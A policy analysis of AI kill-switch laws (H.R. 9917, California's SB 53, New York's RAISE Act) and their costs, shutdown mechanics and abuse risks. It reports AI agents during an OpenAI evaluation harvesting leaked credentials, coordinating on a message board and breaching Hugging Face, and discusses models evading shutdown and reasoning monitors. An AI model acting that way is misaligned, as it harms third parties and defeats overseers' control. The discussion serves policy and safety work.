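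The coalition did not get its main request, which was to base coverage on a model's risk instead of the developer's size. The final revenue threshold was five times the committee's figure. The signed act also went against the objectors by defining a catastrophe as harm to more than 50 people, down from 100 in the July 8 text, so developers have to consider somewhat smaller disasters.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to the cost objection. The committee said it added the revenue threshold to avoid overburdening startups, and it delayed audits until 2030 because there were so few auditors. But Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 probably mattered more than any letter, and his reasons were mixed. Besides his concern about smaller models, he worried about curtailing innovation and thought the bill applied strict standards to harmless uses of large models. The legislature then followed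 a working group he had appointed, which recommended transparency and incident reporting.

### The RAISE Act and the Illinois exception

New York started with a narrower bill than SB 1047. According to National Law Review, the version of the RAISE Act that passed in June 2025 did not require a kill switch or hold companies liable simply for building a product on a frontier model. Its sponsors had learned from SB 1047's failure, but the trade groups still asked for a veto.

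The final version of New York's act adds California's revenue test, cuts the maximum penalties by 90 percent, and doesn't require outside audits. The version that California's committee compared with SB 53 in July 2025 required audits, which the committee considered arguably the most significant difference between the two bills. New York kept its deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's.

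Hochul herself complained about vague obligations, so legal uncertainty seems to have influenced her at least as much as expense. In the resulting compromise, Tech:NYC did not get the veto it wanted, but its members got a law much closer to the one they already had to follow in California.

The objection doesn't always succeed. In May 2026, NetChoice asked the Illinois legislature to remove the audits from SB 315, but the governor signed the bill in July with the audits still in it. By then two other states had similar laws without audits, so the bill's other duties may have seemed familiar and the audits may have been the only new thing to argue about.

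### Which developers took which side

AI developers have disagreed about these bills. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 in 2024. Anthropic, which had asked for changes and got some of them, told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported the bill. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. The California trade groups acknowledged such differences in their letter, where they warned legislators about "competing viewpoints in industry" and the danger of granting competitive advantages.

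Each company had something to gain. Anthropic already published a safety plan, so a law requiring one would cost it little and stop competitors from saving money by doing less. Meta was then releasing its most capable models as open weights, so rules that made developers responsible for other people's modifications would have hurt it more than companies that kept their weights private. OpenAI argued that such rules belonged at the federal level, where it would have only one set to follow. Musk had been warning about AI for years, but SB 1047 would also have constrained OpenAI, which he was suing.

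Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups, few of which would meet the thresholds in these laws. The firm could still lose money if the laws discouraged developers from releasing free models that its startups use, or if they reduced the value of a startup that hoped to become a frontier developer.

Because of these interests, some critics argue that large developers favor safety laws because compliance costs keep out smaller competitors. The economic basis for this argument is that, as NetChoice says, "large incumbents can more easily absorb" the burden. But if keeping out competitors were the main motive, the largest companies would probably support the laws and want them to cover small firms too.

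The record mostly contradicts the claim that large AI companies support safety laws in order to burden startups. Google and Meta belonged to the group that urged a veto of the RAISE Act, and three of the largest developers opposed SB 1047. Anthropic did support regulation, but in July 2025 it suggested exempting companies with less than $100 million in revenue, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted to burden startups. The committee cited that suggestion when it added the same figure to SB 53.

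Opponents of SB 53 made the clearest request to cover smaller developers. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies argued that small firms could build dangerous models, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. They may have been right about the danger, and Newsom had made a similar point. But a test based only on risk could have imposed the same paperwork on a company with far less money, which is what the objectors said they feared.

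A weaker version of the claim is more convincing. A developer that already tests its models and publishes the results can gain from a law that makes its large competitors do the same. That would explain Anthropic's support for SB 53 fairly well, although the company may also believe its warnings about AI. The advantage would be over other large developers, not startups, and it would be small if those competitors were already doing most of the required testing and publishing, as supporters of SB 53 said.

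By September 2026, more AI companies were publicly supporting regulation. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes the industry's increasingly urgent warnings and Washington's reluctance to act on them. *Top AI companies call for safety measures* (Revell, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the companies raising safety concerns, while critics worry about innovation, competition and China. General appeals are weaker evidence of support than a position on a particular bill. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators in 2023 that a federal agency should license powerful models, but his company opposed SB 1047 a year later.

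### Whether high thresholds spare small firms

Supporters respond to the complaint about startups by saying that the laws don't apply to most of them. Those who wrote to the committee in favor of SB 53 said it would impose "no burden on smaller companies" and called its demands on large ones "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". Bhargava makes a similar point about the Kill Switch Act, whose revenue threshold she considers very high.

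This answers the claim about direct costs, and NetChoice's testimony on Illinois does not really address it. NetChoice said startups would suffer disproportionately, even though the audits it criticized applied only to large frontier developers. Its best argument is that investors might pay less for a young company if they expect it to face unknown costs once it succeeds. But those costs would begin only when a company reached $500 million in yearly revenue, so the discount should be modest unless investors expect the rules to become much more burdensome.

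Opponents can also reply that developers will pass their costs on to customers. In the invented example, a developer with $500 million in revenue would have to raise its prices by 1 percent to recover its $5 million. A software vendor that spent $10 million a year on access to its models would pay an extra $100,000 a year. If the vendor bought from the developer with $10 billion in revenue instead, it would pay an extra $5,000. Competition between developers might keep either increase smaller.

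Customers can also bear costs that don't appear in the price. The California coalition pointed out that a developer may know little about an incident in a system that another company runs. To meet its reporting duty, the developer might require vendors to keep records and report incidents to it quickly. A small vendor would have little power to refuse, and would take on some of the paperwork that the threshold was supposed to spare it. If a developer stopped offering open-weight models because of the legal risk, the companies that relied on them would have to pay for a hosted model or use an older one. That could cost a startup far more than a 1 percent price increase.

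Another worry is that thresholds can change. A $500 million revenue test will cover more companies as the AI industry grows, even if nobody amends the law. Governments can also lower the threshold, though California's legislature would have to pass a new act to do so. The July draft of SB 53 let the Attorney General revise the definition of a large developer, but limited that definition to "well-resourced large developers at the frontier". The Kill Switch Act puts no such limit on its yearly revisions, so a growing company has more reason to worry about that bill's threshold than about California's.

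## The objection that existing systems would have to be rebuilt

Developers already above the Kill Switch Act's threshold have a more immediate worry than growing companies do, because their models are in use and may lack the shutdown functions the bill requires. Monique Bhargava raised this problem in her TechTarget interview but didn't specify which systems she meant. The difficulty of complying depends greatly on how a model is distributed. A developer already has most of the controls it needs to stop a model on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that other people have downloaded.

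The text from the U.S. Congress has no transition period for systems already in use. CISA has 90 days to issue the shutdown rule, and federal rules ordinarily take effect at least 30 days after publication. A developer could therefore have to comply on about day 120, two months before the agency's voluntary standards are due. A company that lacked the required functions for those two months could owe $120 million at the maximum fine of $2 million a day.

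CISA could avoid this by giving companies more time in the rule, which the bill doesn't forbid. It might also miss its deadline, since an agency normally has to publish a draft and consider comments first. But companies can't count on either. CISA would also have to reissue the rule every year, so a system that complied one year might need more work the next.

### How a hosted model stops

When a customer asks the bank's assistant a question, the vendor's software adds a secret key that identifies the vendor's account and sends both to the developer. The request then passes through several steps, and the bill's powers apply at different steps.

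| Step | What happens there | Power that acts there |
|---|---|---|
| Account check | Software compares the key with a list of active accounts | Suspending one account, or ending access for everyone |
| Rate limit | A counter delays or refuses requests from an account that sends too many | None of the four, but slowing a model is a milder step that CISA must consider |
| Inference server | A computer runs the model and produces the answer piece by piece | Stopping inference |
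| Weights | The server uses a copy of the weights that it loaded from storage | Shutting the model down |

Closing the entrance stops new requests, but the servers may still finish requests they have already accepted, and the developer's staff may reach the model by another route. Stopping inference prevents both. Large services usually restart failed servers automatically, so an operator also has to set the number of running copies to zero. A full shutdown would then remove the weights from every server and prevent anyone from loading them again, while keeping a copy in storage, as the bill requires after an emergency order.

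Bhargava says that the models themselves need the shutdown function, but the developer of a hosted model can put it in the surrounding software and leave the model unchanged. A developer that runs several models on the same software can add a control once to cover both old and new ones. Calling most of this work "rebuilding" is therefore misleading.

Developers also have ordinary business reasons to have these controls, since they already cut off customers who don't pay, limit traffic at busy times and retire old models. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", since "you literally unplug a cable". Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* objects that powerful systems run across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull. Both points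 can be true. A developer with servers in a dozen buildings needs a command that reaches all of them, and must test it before an emergency.

Suspending one user is harder than stopping everything. A software vendor often sends all its customers' questions under a single key, so the developer can identify the vendor but not the person typing. If one customer of one bank were misusing the assistant, the developer could suspend the vendor, which would cut off every bank it serves, or ask the vendor to identify the customer. To suspend that customer directly, the developer would need vendors to attach a user code to each request. This is a small job for each vendor, but there may be thousands of vendors.

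Suspending a "use pattern" requires software that examines the requests themselves. Many developers already run classifiers, smaller AI systems that flag dangerous requests, but each new pattern means more training and testing.

### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic's response to the federal order against it is the best evidence of what a developer can already do. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It prohibited access by foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. The company announced the same day that it was disabling both models for every customer, while its other models stayed available.

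Anthropic therefore had a way to cut off a particular model completely, and it worked quickly. But the company could not carry out the selective cutoff that the government had ordered because, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

Two weeks later, the government allowed more than 100 companies and institutions to use Mythos 5 again, Fatimah (2026) reports in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*. The permission covered listed organizations, including their foreign employees, so Anthropic could now sort customers just by which organization an account belonged to. The two-week gap doesn't show how technically difficult this change was, because Anthropic was waiting for the government's approval.

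H.R. 9917 mentions accounts, users and patterns of use, and would not require a company to sort people by nationality. Anthropic could evidently control access by account, so the episode counts against the claim that developers of hosted models could not comply. It supports the narrower objection that a company can select only by facts it has already recorded. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they now need controls for checking users' nationality. Adding such controls to a service with hundreds of millions of users would be a large project and would obviously reduce users' privacy.

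Anthropic also restricted a pattern of use by training a classifier, during the suspension, to recognize the technique that had worried the government. It says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, so customers still get an answer. But the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. A developer can add this kind of control in a couple of weeks, at least if it already has similar ones, though the result is imprecise.

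The lack of a selective switch caused problems for customers. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reports that more than a hundred cybersecurity and technology executives asked the administration to lift the ban, complaining that it had taken the best models away from the people who defend computer systems. The models were only three days old, so few of the executives' companies can have depended heavily on them. Suddenly suspending a model that businesses had used for a year would probably do more damage.

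### Clouds and other companies' products

Many customers reach a model through a cloud company instead of the model's developer. On June 12, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to Claude Fable 5 for all users in all regions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5*. The affected service was Amazon Bedrock, through which AWS sells access to models, according to the notice reproduced in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Anthropic had to ask because Amazon controlled access through Bedrock.

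Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology consider this a general feature of AI shutdowns. They write in *AI Kill Switches* that people can intervene at many levels, from chips and data centers to networks and software, and that each level has an "intervention owner" who may not be the developer. Someone who orders a shutdown has to know where the incident is coming from, who owns the right control and how to reach them.

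Cloud providers already have the technical means to withdraw a model. AWS routinely removes retired models from all its regions, after which requests to them fail. According to its documentation, customers who have a private arrangement with the model's provider can be exempt, so an emergency procedure would need a way to find them too. It would also have to work without the notice that precedes a retirement.

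The developer and the cloud provider would mostly have to change their contract. The developer needs a right to immediate removal, a contact who answers at night, and confirmation that every copy has stopped. CISA would have to decide whether such a right counts as the "technical capability" that the bill requires, or whether a developer must have its own switch inside Amazon's data centers. Requiring a switch would cost much more, and it would give each developer a way into another company's systems that attackers might exploit.

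A developer can cut off software vendors that build its model into their products without changing the vendors' software. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) reports that GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, lost access to Fable 5 along with the cloud platforms. Sessions already running began to fail, while new requests fell back to an alternative.

The missing part is a fallback, which only the vendor can build and test. A substitute model may format its answers differently or fail at a task the original handled well. A vendor whose program sorts insurance claims, for example, would have to run old claims through the substitute before trusting it with new ones. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, advises organizations to plan for a shutdown because one could disrupt their daily operations. Such a plan is sensible even without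 the bill, since an ordinary outage can also make a model unavailable.

Some vendors also fine-tune a model on their own data. If the developer hosts the altered version, a shutdown command aimed only at the original could leave it running. The developer would need an up-to-date record of which versions came from which model.

### Copies outside the developer's control

Suppose a developer licenses a model to a defense contractor, which runs it in its own building with no internet connection. The developer can end the license but has no technical way to stop the model. The contractor can stop it, so a shutdown capability exists, but the wrong company has it.

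A developer could gain remote control by adding an activation check, which stops software unless it regularly receives permission to keep running. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, suggested to Hall that manufacturers could build a similar check into data-center chips, so that each chip would stop unless it received an approved message every minute. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that need a valid license to operate. According to Axios, versions of this technology already exist, but the think tank says they would need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

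These checks suit new equipment better than existing equipment. Chips already in data centers may stay there for years, and a developer could change an existing private installation only with the customer's help. With the check in place, a broken connection could also stop a model that was otherwise working well. The contractor chose a disconnected system partly to avoid depending on anyone outside, so it would have good reason to refuse the change.

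It is unclear whether H.R. 9917 would cover such installations. The bill applies to a developer because it offers hosted access, but the developer's duty to be able to stop inference could then extend to copies on customers' machines. CISA could resolve this by letting the customer operate the shutdown switch, provided the developer can contact the customer at any hour.

The objection is right about open-weight models. The developer can shut down its own hosted version and take down the download page, and each cloud provider that offers the model can shut down its copies, but no one can find and stop all the copies people have already downloaded. Vermeer called a global shutdown "an almost impossible thing to do".

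In an August interview that his office posted, Rep. Ted Lieu said the bill as written would not affect open-weight models. He called them a "difficult problem" because users can change them however they like once the weights are on the internet. He left open the possibility of including them in an "alert system" later.

OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open-source ones, to soon match the hacking abilities of the models that broke into Hugging Face. A bill that covers only hosted models would miss the open ones and apply only to the systems that are easiest to stop. But requiring developers to be able to stop every copy would in effect ban the release of open weights, since no engineering after release could meet the requirement. To reduce the danger from open-weight models, Congress would have to impose duties that apply before release, such as testing.

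### Agents and the credentials they hold

Stopping a model's inference prevents an agent from choosing its next action but does not undo the actions it has already taken. If the bank's assistant has scheduled a thousand refunds, the payment system may still carry them out after the model has stopped. Any password or access key the agent obtained also remains valid until its issuer cancels it.

The Hugging Face breach involved both difficulties. The agents had found 14 Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and shared them with one another. OpenAI could stop the agents but could not cancel another company's credentials. Halting one suspicious agent would also have made little difference, because about 1,200 agents had coordinated through the improvised message board and about 700 had taken part in the attack, according to a letter to OpenAI from Representative Greg Casar, a Texas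 Democrat (Casar, 2026).

Companies can now buy products that do part of this job. MuleSoft, owned by the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can stop a single request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account. It then blocks the credentials the agent needs. Salesforce says the stop order holds even if an agent tries to avoid it, but such a product can presumably block only credentials it manages or knows about. The deployer would still have to list its agents, what each can access and which programs each has started. A company that adopted agents one department at a time may have no such list.

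OpenAI's response to the breach gives a better idea of what a large retrofit involves. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first paused inference in its research clusters for frontier-model runs that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It soon restored a limited, more secure way of running code, then examined each workload to decide whether it could resume. It also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In mid-August, a significant number of workloads were still waiting for stronger isolation. The new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the inference it covers.

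Little of this effort went into the switch, which OpenAI already had. The time and money went into isolating agents and detecting bad behavior, neither of which H.R. 9917 requires, so the example is weak evidence for opponents who say the Kill Switch Act would require slow, expensive retrofits. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) also use the term "deployment corrections", the bill's name for its milder steps, and divide the process into preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery. The bill's four powers fall almost entirely under execution, which is the cheapest part for a hosted model.

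It may also be the least useful part by itself, since staff let the evaluation continue after the June 27 alert. OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' written reasoning but was not running it on these tests. The company says the current version of that software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. After the most serious alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, a run continued unless someone decided to stop it. Reversing that default takes people on call and some tolerance for false alarms, but no new model and hardly any new software.

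OpenAI eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without human approval, and it told two House Democrats that it was developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). That would help with agents that act faster than staff can respond, but it would also make false alarms more disruptive, particularly if the same system ever controlled models that customers use.

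### How other rules treat existing systems

The European Union's AI Act began imposing duties on developers of general-purpose models on August 2, 2025, but gives developers until August 2, 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then. The European Commission gained the power to require a model's withdrawal or recall in August 2026 (The Next Web, *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*, 2026). The act also requires "high-risk" systems, such as some that sort job applicants, to have a stop button or something similar. Most high-risk systems already in use when those duties begin will be exempt until their makers significantly change the design.

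Developers had replaced many mid-2025 models before the two-year grace period was half over, while Fable 5, which came out in June 2026, gets no extra time. The European duties on general-purpose models are largely documentation, testing and reporting, so delaying them for old models does limited harm. But a two-year exemption from a shutdown duty could cover a dangerous model for its whole commercial life. It would also give developers a reason to rush releases before the cutoff date.

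American nuclear regulation protects existing plants in another way, through the backfit rule, which has had roughly its present form since the 1980s. Before imposing most new requirements on a plant it has already licensed, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must find that the change would substantially increase protection and that the improvement justifies the cost. The commission can skip the cost test when a change is needed to protect the public adequately or to bring a plant into compliance with existing rules.

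In March 2012, after the Fukushima disaster in Japan, the commission used the exception for adequate protection to order American plants to prepare ways of cooling their reactors during a long loss of power. Each plant had until its second refueling after submitting a plan, or the end of 2016 if that came first, so owners could do much of the work while the reactor was shut down for refueling. But in 2015 the commission decided not to require filters on the emergency vents of certain older reactors, because its analysis found too little benefit.

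The comparison with AI is weak in one important respect. The nuclear regulator can estimate what a change would achieve because it has licensed every plant's design and has decades of data on how equipment fails. No agency has approved any frontier model's shutdown system, and nobody can calculate with much confidence how much a better one would reduce the risk. If CISA had to pass a strict cost test before issuing its first rule, it might never issue one. The test would make more sense for the yearly revisions, because by then companies will have spent money to meet an earlier version.

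The most expensive of these retrofits was on American railroads. In September 2008 a commuter train ran a red signal at Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The next month Congress required positive train control, which automatically stops a train before certain collisions and derailments, on main lines that carry passengers or some very toxic cargo. Congress set a deadline of the end of 2015.

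The railroads missed the deadline. They had to equip tracks and locomotives, acquire radio spectrum and make their systems work together, because one company's trains often run on another's lines. In October 2015 Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018 and allowed extensions to the end of 2020. The Federal Railroad Administration announced on December 29, 2020 that the system was operating on all 57,536 miles of route that required it. The large freight railroads say they spent more than $10 billion. In its 2010 rule, the agency had estimated 20-year costs of about $10 billion to $13 billion and safety benefits of less than $1 billion.

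That record supports the objectors, because Congress set a deadline before the technology was ready and the cost far exceeded the safety benefits that the government itself expected. But the delay also did harm. In December 2017, an Amtrak train derailed on a curve at DuPont, Washington, killing three people. Federal investigators concluded that positive train control would have prevented the derailment. The system would have been working by then under the original deadline.

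A hosted AI model is easier to change than a railroad network because the developer runs it in a limited number of data centers and can update the software in all of them without sending crews to thousands of miles of track. The railroads' experience is more relevant to agents and cloud services, where a shutdown requires several companies' systems to work together. If a deadline for those systems comes before common standards do, companies could build incompatible switches and have to replace them.

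### A phase-in by type of system

The objection is strong for agents but weak for hosted models, so a single grace period would be too short for one and too long for the other. CISA could set separate deadlines in its rule, although Congress would give companies more certainty by putting them in the bill.

| Type of system | How far the objection holds | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted by its developer | Hardly at all for a full stop, somewhat for suspending single users | Require a full stop as soon as the rule takes effect, and allow about six months for the rest |
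| Resold through a cloud | Partly, because the cloud holds the switch | Accept a contractual right to immediate removal, with a few months to negotiate it |
| Built into another firm's software | Weak for the developer, stronger for the vendor | Let the vendor comply with a switch on its own product, and allow time to test a fallback |
| Copies on customers' machines | Strong for existing installations | Let the customer hold the switch, and apply any activation check only to new contracts |
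| Agents with credentials | Strong where nobody has a list of agents and their access | Start with new agents, and add older ones when their credentials come up for renewal |
| Open-weight models already released | Complete | Exempt downloaded copies, and put any new duty before release |

The periods in the table are rough judgments, because no one has published a count of how many systems lack each function. CISA could collect one cheaply by requiring each covered company to report, soon after enactment, what it can already stop and how long that takes. A drill would test whether the reports are accurate. Feldgoise and colleagues include verification among the questions to settle before anyone orders a shutdown, but H.R. 9917 provides for verification only after a company has carried out a shutdown order.

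The date for CISA's standards should also come before the date for the bill's detailed requirements. Fully stopping hosted models doesn't have to wait for those standards, since Anthropic did it within hours.

A general exemption for existing models would be a mistake. It would leave out the systems people now use, and in many cases it would save little, because the same control software can serve both old and new models. Developers deserve more protection from the yearly revisions than from the first rule. Congress could follow the nuclear rule and let CISA change the technical requirements for a compliant system only if the gain in safety justified the cost, with an exception for urgent dangers.

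California may have to settle these questions before Congress does. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that in September Governor Newsom revived the kill switch idea from the bill he vetoed in 2024. Five days after that report, his office named experts to help carry out his AI executive order (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026).

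## Objections to a government shutdown power

Even if every developer could install a shutdown system for free, people would still disagree about whether the government should be able to order developers to use it. Much of that disagreement goes back to June 2026, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and customers everywhere lost access to both within hours.

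### The June 2026 order

On June 12 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter that required a license before any foreign national could use the models. The letter did not order a shutdown. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public comment period that normally precedes a rule. The bureau had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but the government had never enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

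The restriction applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, because of the "deemed export" rule. Under that rule, releasing controlled technology to a French citizen in California counts as exporting it to France. Because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, it disabled both models for everyone.

The letter cited two legal provisions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation meant to keep American technology away from the military-intelligence services of certain countries. That regulation might justify refusing access to someone who works for the Chinese military, but it is harder to see how it justifies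 cutting off a Canadian nurse or an engineer in Anthropic's own office.

Lawyers also doubt that using a model over the internet is an export, since the weights stay on the developer's servers. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce had consistently held that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and Rozenshtein suggests it did so because existing rules had not traditionally covered it.

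Commerce could have argued that the model's answers were the export. The export rules define "technology" to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, which might cover instructions for a hacking tool. But a contributor to the Harvard Law Review's blog on executive power points out that the letter named the models themselves and did not mention particular outputs or the controlled items they might help someone make.

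The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the weakness Amazon had reportedly found in Fable 5's safeguards could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read code and repair it. Anthropic said other public models could find the same minor weaknesses, and that applying this standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

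An outsider can't easily tell who was right. The letter gave no details of the danger, so it gave Anthropic no standard to meet. On June 26 Commerce let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. But Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, found it unclear what the company had done to satisfy the government.

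Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and both models returned on July 1. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks, cooperate on procedures for future models and report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed, and the second condition could cover almost anything.

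In the same month, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process wasn't "quite" what the company considered optimal. A company that agrees to a request has no order to appeal, and H.R. 9917 would not change that.

### Abuse and unclear criteria

Rozenshtein thinks the June order had at least a plausible legal basis. He objects that it was a "standardless export letter" based on disputed facts, and that its target, Anthropic, was already fighting the administration. The Defense Department had declared the company a supply-chain risk in March, after talks failed over the limits Anthropic wanted on military uses of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to control other companies' models with similar hacking abilities.

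None of this proves that the order was a punishment. Mythos 5 was Anthropic's strongest cybersecurity model, and Commerce restored access within three weeks, which it didn't need to do if it was determined to hurt the company. But without a published standard, neither Anthropic nor Commerce could show whether the company had been treated fairly.

Klaassen and Frazier complain that kill-switch proposals are unclear. H.R. 9917 is unclear mainly about when a shutdown order is justified. The bill defines loss of control so broadly that an official looking for an excuse to order a shutdown could probably find one.

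The bill's other safeguards would make such an excuse less useful. An order must be proportionate to the incident, so a trivial incident should not justify a full shutdown. The table compares the bill's procedure with what happened in June.

| | June export-control order | Order under H.R. 9917 |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | National security, with no details in the letter | A finding that one of four kinds of incident has occurred |
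| Consultation | No interagency review | The Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |
| Limit on the response | None in the letter | Proportionate to the incident's nature and immediacy |
| Congress | An official answered questions at a hearing in July | The Secretary must report the finding and each action ordered |
| Courts | Export law excludes most ordinary review | The D.C. Circuit can review the order |
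| End date | None; Commerce lifted it after 18 days | None |

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required none (S&P Global, 2026). H.R. 9917 would require the Secretary to ask for the other officials' advice, but not to follow it. Someone at Commerce might have known, for example, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws.

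Court review is probably the most valuable addition. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from most of the court review that agencies normally face, so Anthropic would have had few ways to challenge the letter. Under the bill, a developer could argue that no incident had occurred or that the response was excessive. However, its model would stay off during the challenge, because a petition for reconsideration does not suspend the order. Judges also tend to defer to the government on national security, and a developer might win long after its customers had moved to a competitor.

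The report to Congress would put the government's reasons on record, which might discourage a Secretary from acting on a grudge. But the bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish the report, so the public might learn no more than it did in June.

Supporters of legislation, including Lieu and Bullock, reply that the government already shuts down models and that a law would make it do so properly. Anthropic broadly agrees. Days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have the power to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky. He also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

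This argument is convincing only if the new procedure replaces the old one. H.R. 9917 does not limit export controls, so Commerce could send the same letter again. It might prefer to, since a letter requires no incident and gives the company less chance to go to court. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by making its procedure exclusive.

Adding a similar clause to H.R. 9917 would have a drawback. The bill allows orders only after an incident, so officials might be unable to act on a dangerous weakness that nobody had yet exploited. Congress would have to either add a power to act in advance, which is the kind most open to abuse, or accept that the government must sometimes wait for an incident.

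### The switch as a target for attackers

In July 2026 a group of lawyers and technologists argued in the Washington Examiner that a mandatory switch would be dangerous even if used honestly. Their opinion piece, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), opens with a scenario they dismiss as science fiction, in which a rogue AI disables air traffic control and changes the passwords on its own servers to lock out its controllers. They say a switch would not solve the problem and "will invite new risks and dangers" for important infrastructure. They favor rigorous testing and secure design instead.

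Another opinion piece, CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, argues that a kill switch is a backdoor, a deliberate weakness that attackers will look for and eventually find. Its example is the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt phone calls while letting the government listen in. A year later, researchers found a serious flaw in it.

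The comparison is flawed because the government would have held the keys to every Clipper chip, whereas H.R. 9917 gives officials no direct control over a developer's systems. The Secretary would send an order, and the company's staff would carry it out. The closest the bill comes to connecting the government to those systems is a clause that lets CISA use telemetry to check that a company has obeyed.

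Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, discovered the flaw, which let users keep the encryption while blocking police access by forging the data field that provided it. The checksum protecting the field was only 16 bits long, so a computer could find a fake that passed by trying tens of thousands of values. The flaw didn't let strangers listen to calls, though CyberScoop also says it let unauthorized people exploit the backdoor. For AI, this suggests that a model might get around its own off switch, much as in the Washington Examiner's scenario. A developer could reduce that risk by giving the switch separate credentials and keeping it on a network that the developer's AI agents can't reach.

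The bill could make shutdown systems a more attractive target for attackers. Developers can already take their models offline, but the bill could encourage them to build one fast command that works in every data center. A criminal who stole that command could demand a ransom, and a hostile government could use it during a crisis. Even without stealing the command, an attacker could forge an order from Homeland Security, which could work if employees were afraid to delay.

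H.R. 9917 doesn't require companies to secure the switch or verify that an order is genuine, and CISA's shutdown standards would be voluntary. A short addition to the bill could require two employees to approve any full shutdown and call a known number at CISA first. These checks would take a few minutes and stop the simplest attacks. A false shutdown is easier to reverse than a leak, because the developer still has the weights and can restart the model. The harm would depend mostly on what customers needed the model for while it was off.

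### Trust among foreign customers

The June order alarmed American allies. Christophe Grudler, a member of the European Parliament, said it proved that the United States "holds a real 'kill-switch' over essential technologies", according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. His colleague Aura Salla said Europe could not keep building on access that a foreign government might switch off overnight. Asian technology executives used the disruption to advertise their own products.

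On July 16 Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent American diplomats a cable telling them how to respond. It said "There is no government 'magic button'" and that pausing "narrow uses" of a technology was not a kill switch. The first claim is true in that no official could personally turn off Fable 5. But a letter had the same effect within hours, and the pause was not narrow for customers who lost both models.

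In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, Cameron Kerry (2026) compares the embargo with Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about American surveillance, which happened while Kerry was acting secretary of commerce. President Obama assured Americans that one of the programs did not apply to US citizens, which worried people in other countries. The European Union's top court has since struck down two agreements on sending data to the United States. Kerry thinks the June order repeated the mistake of treating allies as adversaries.

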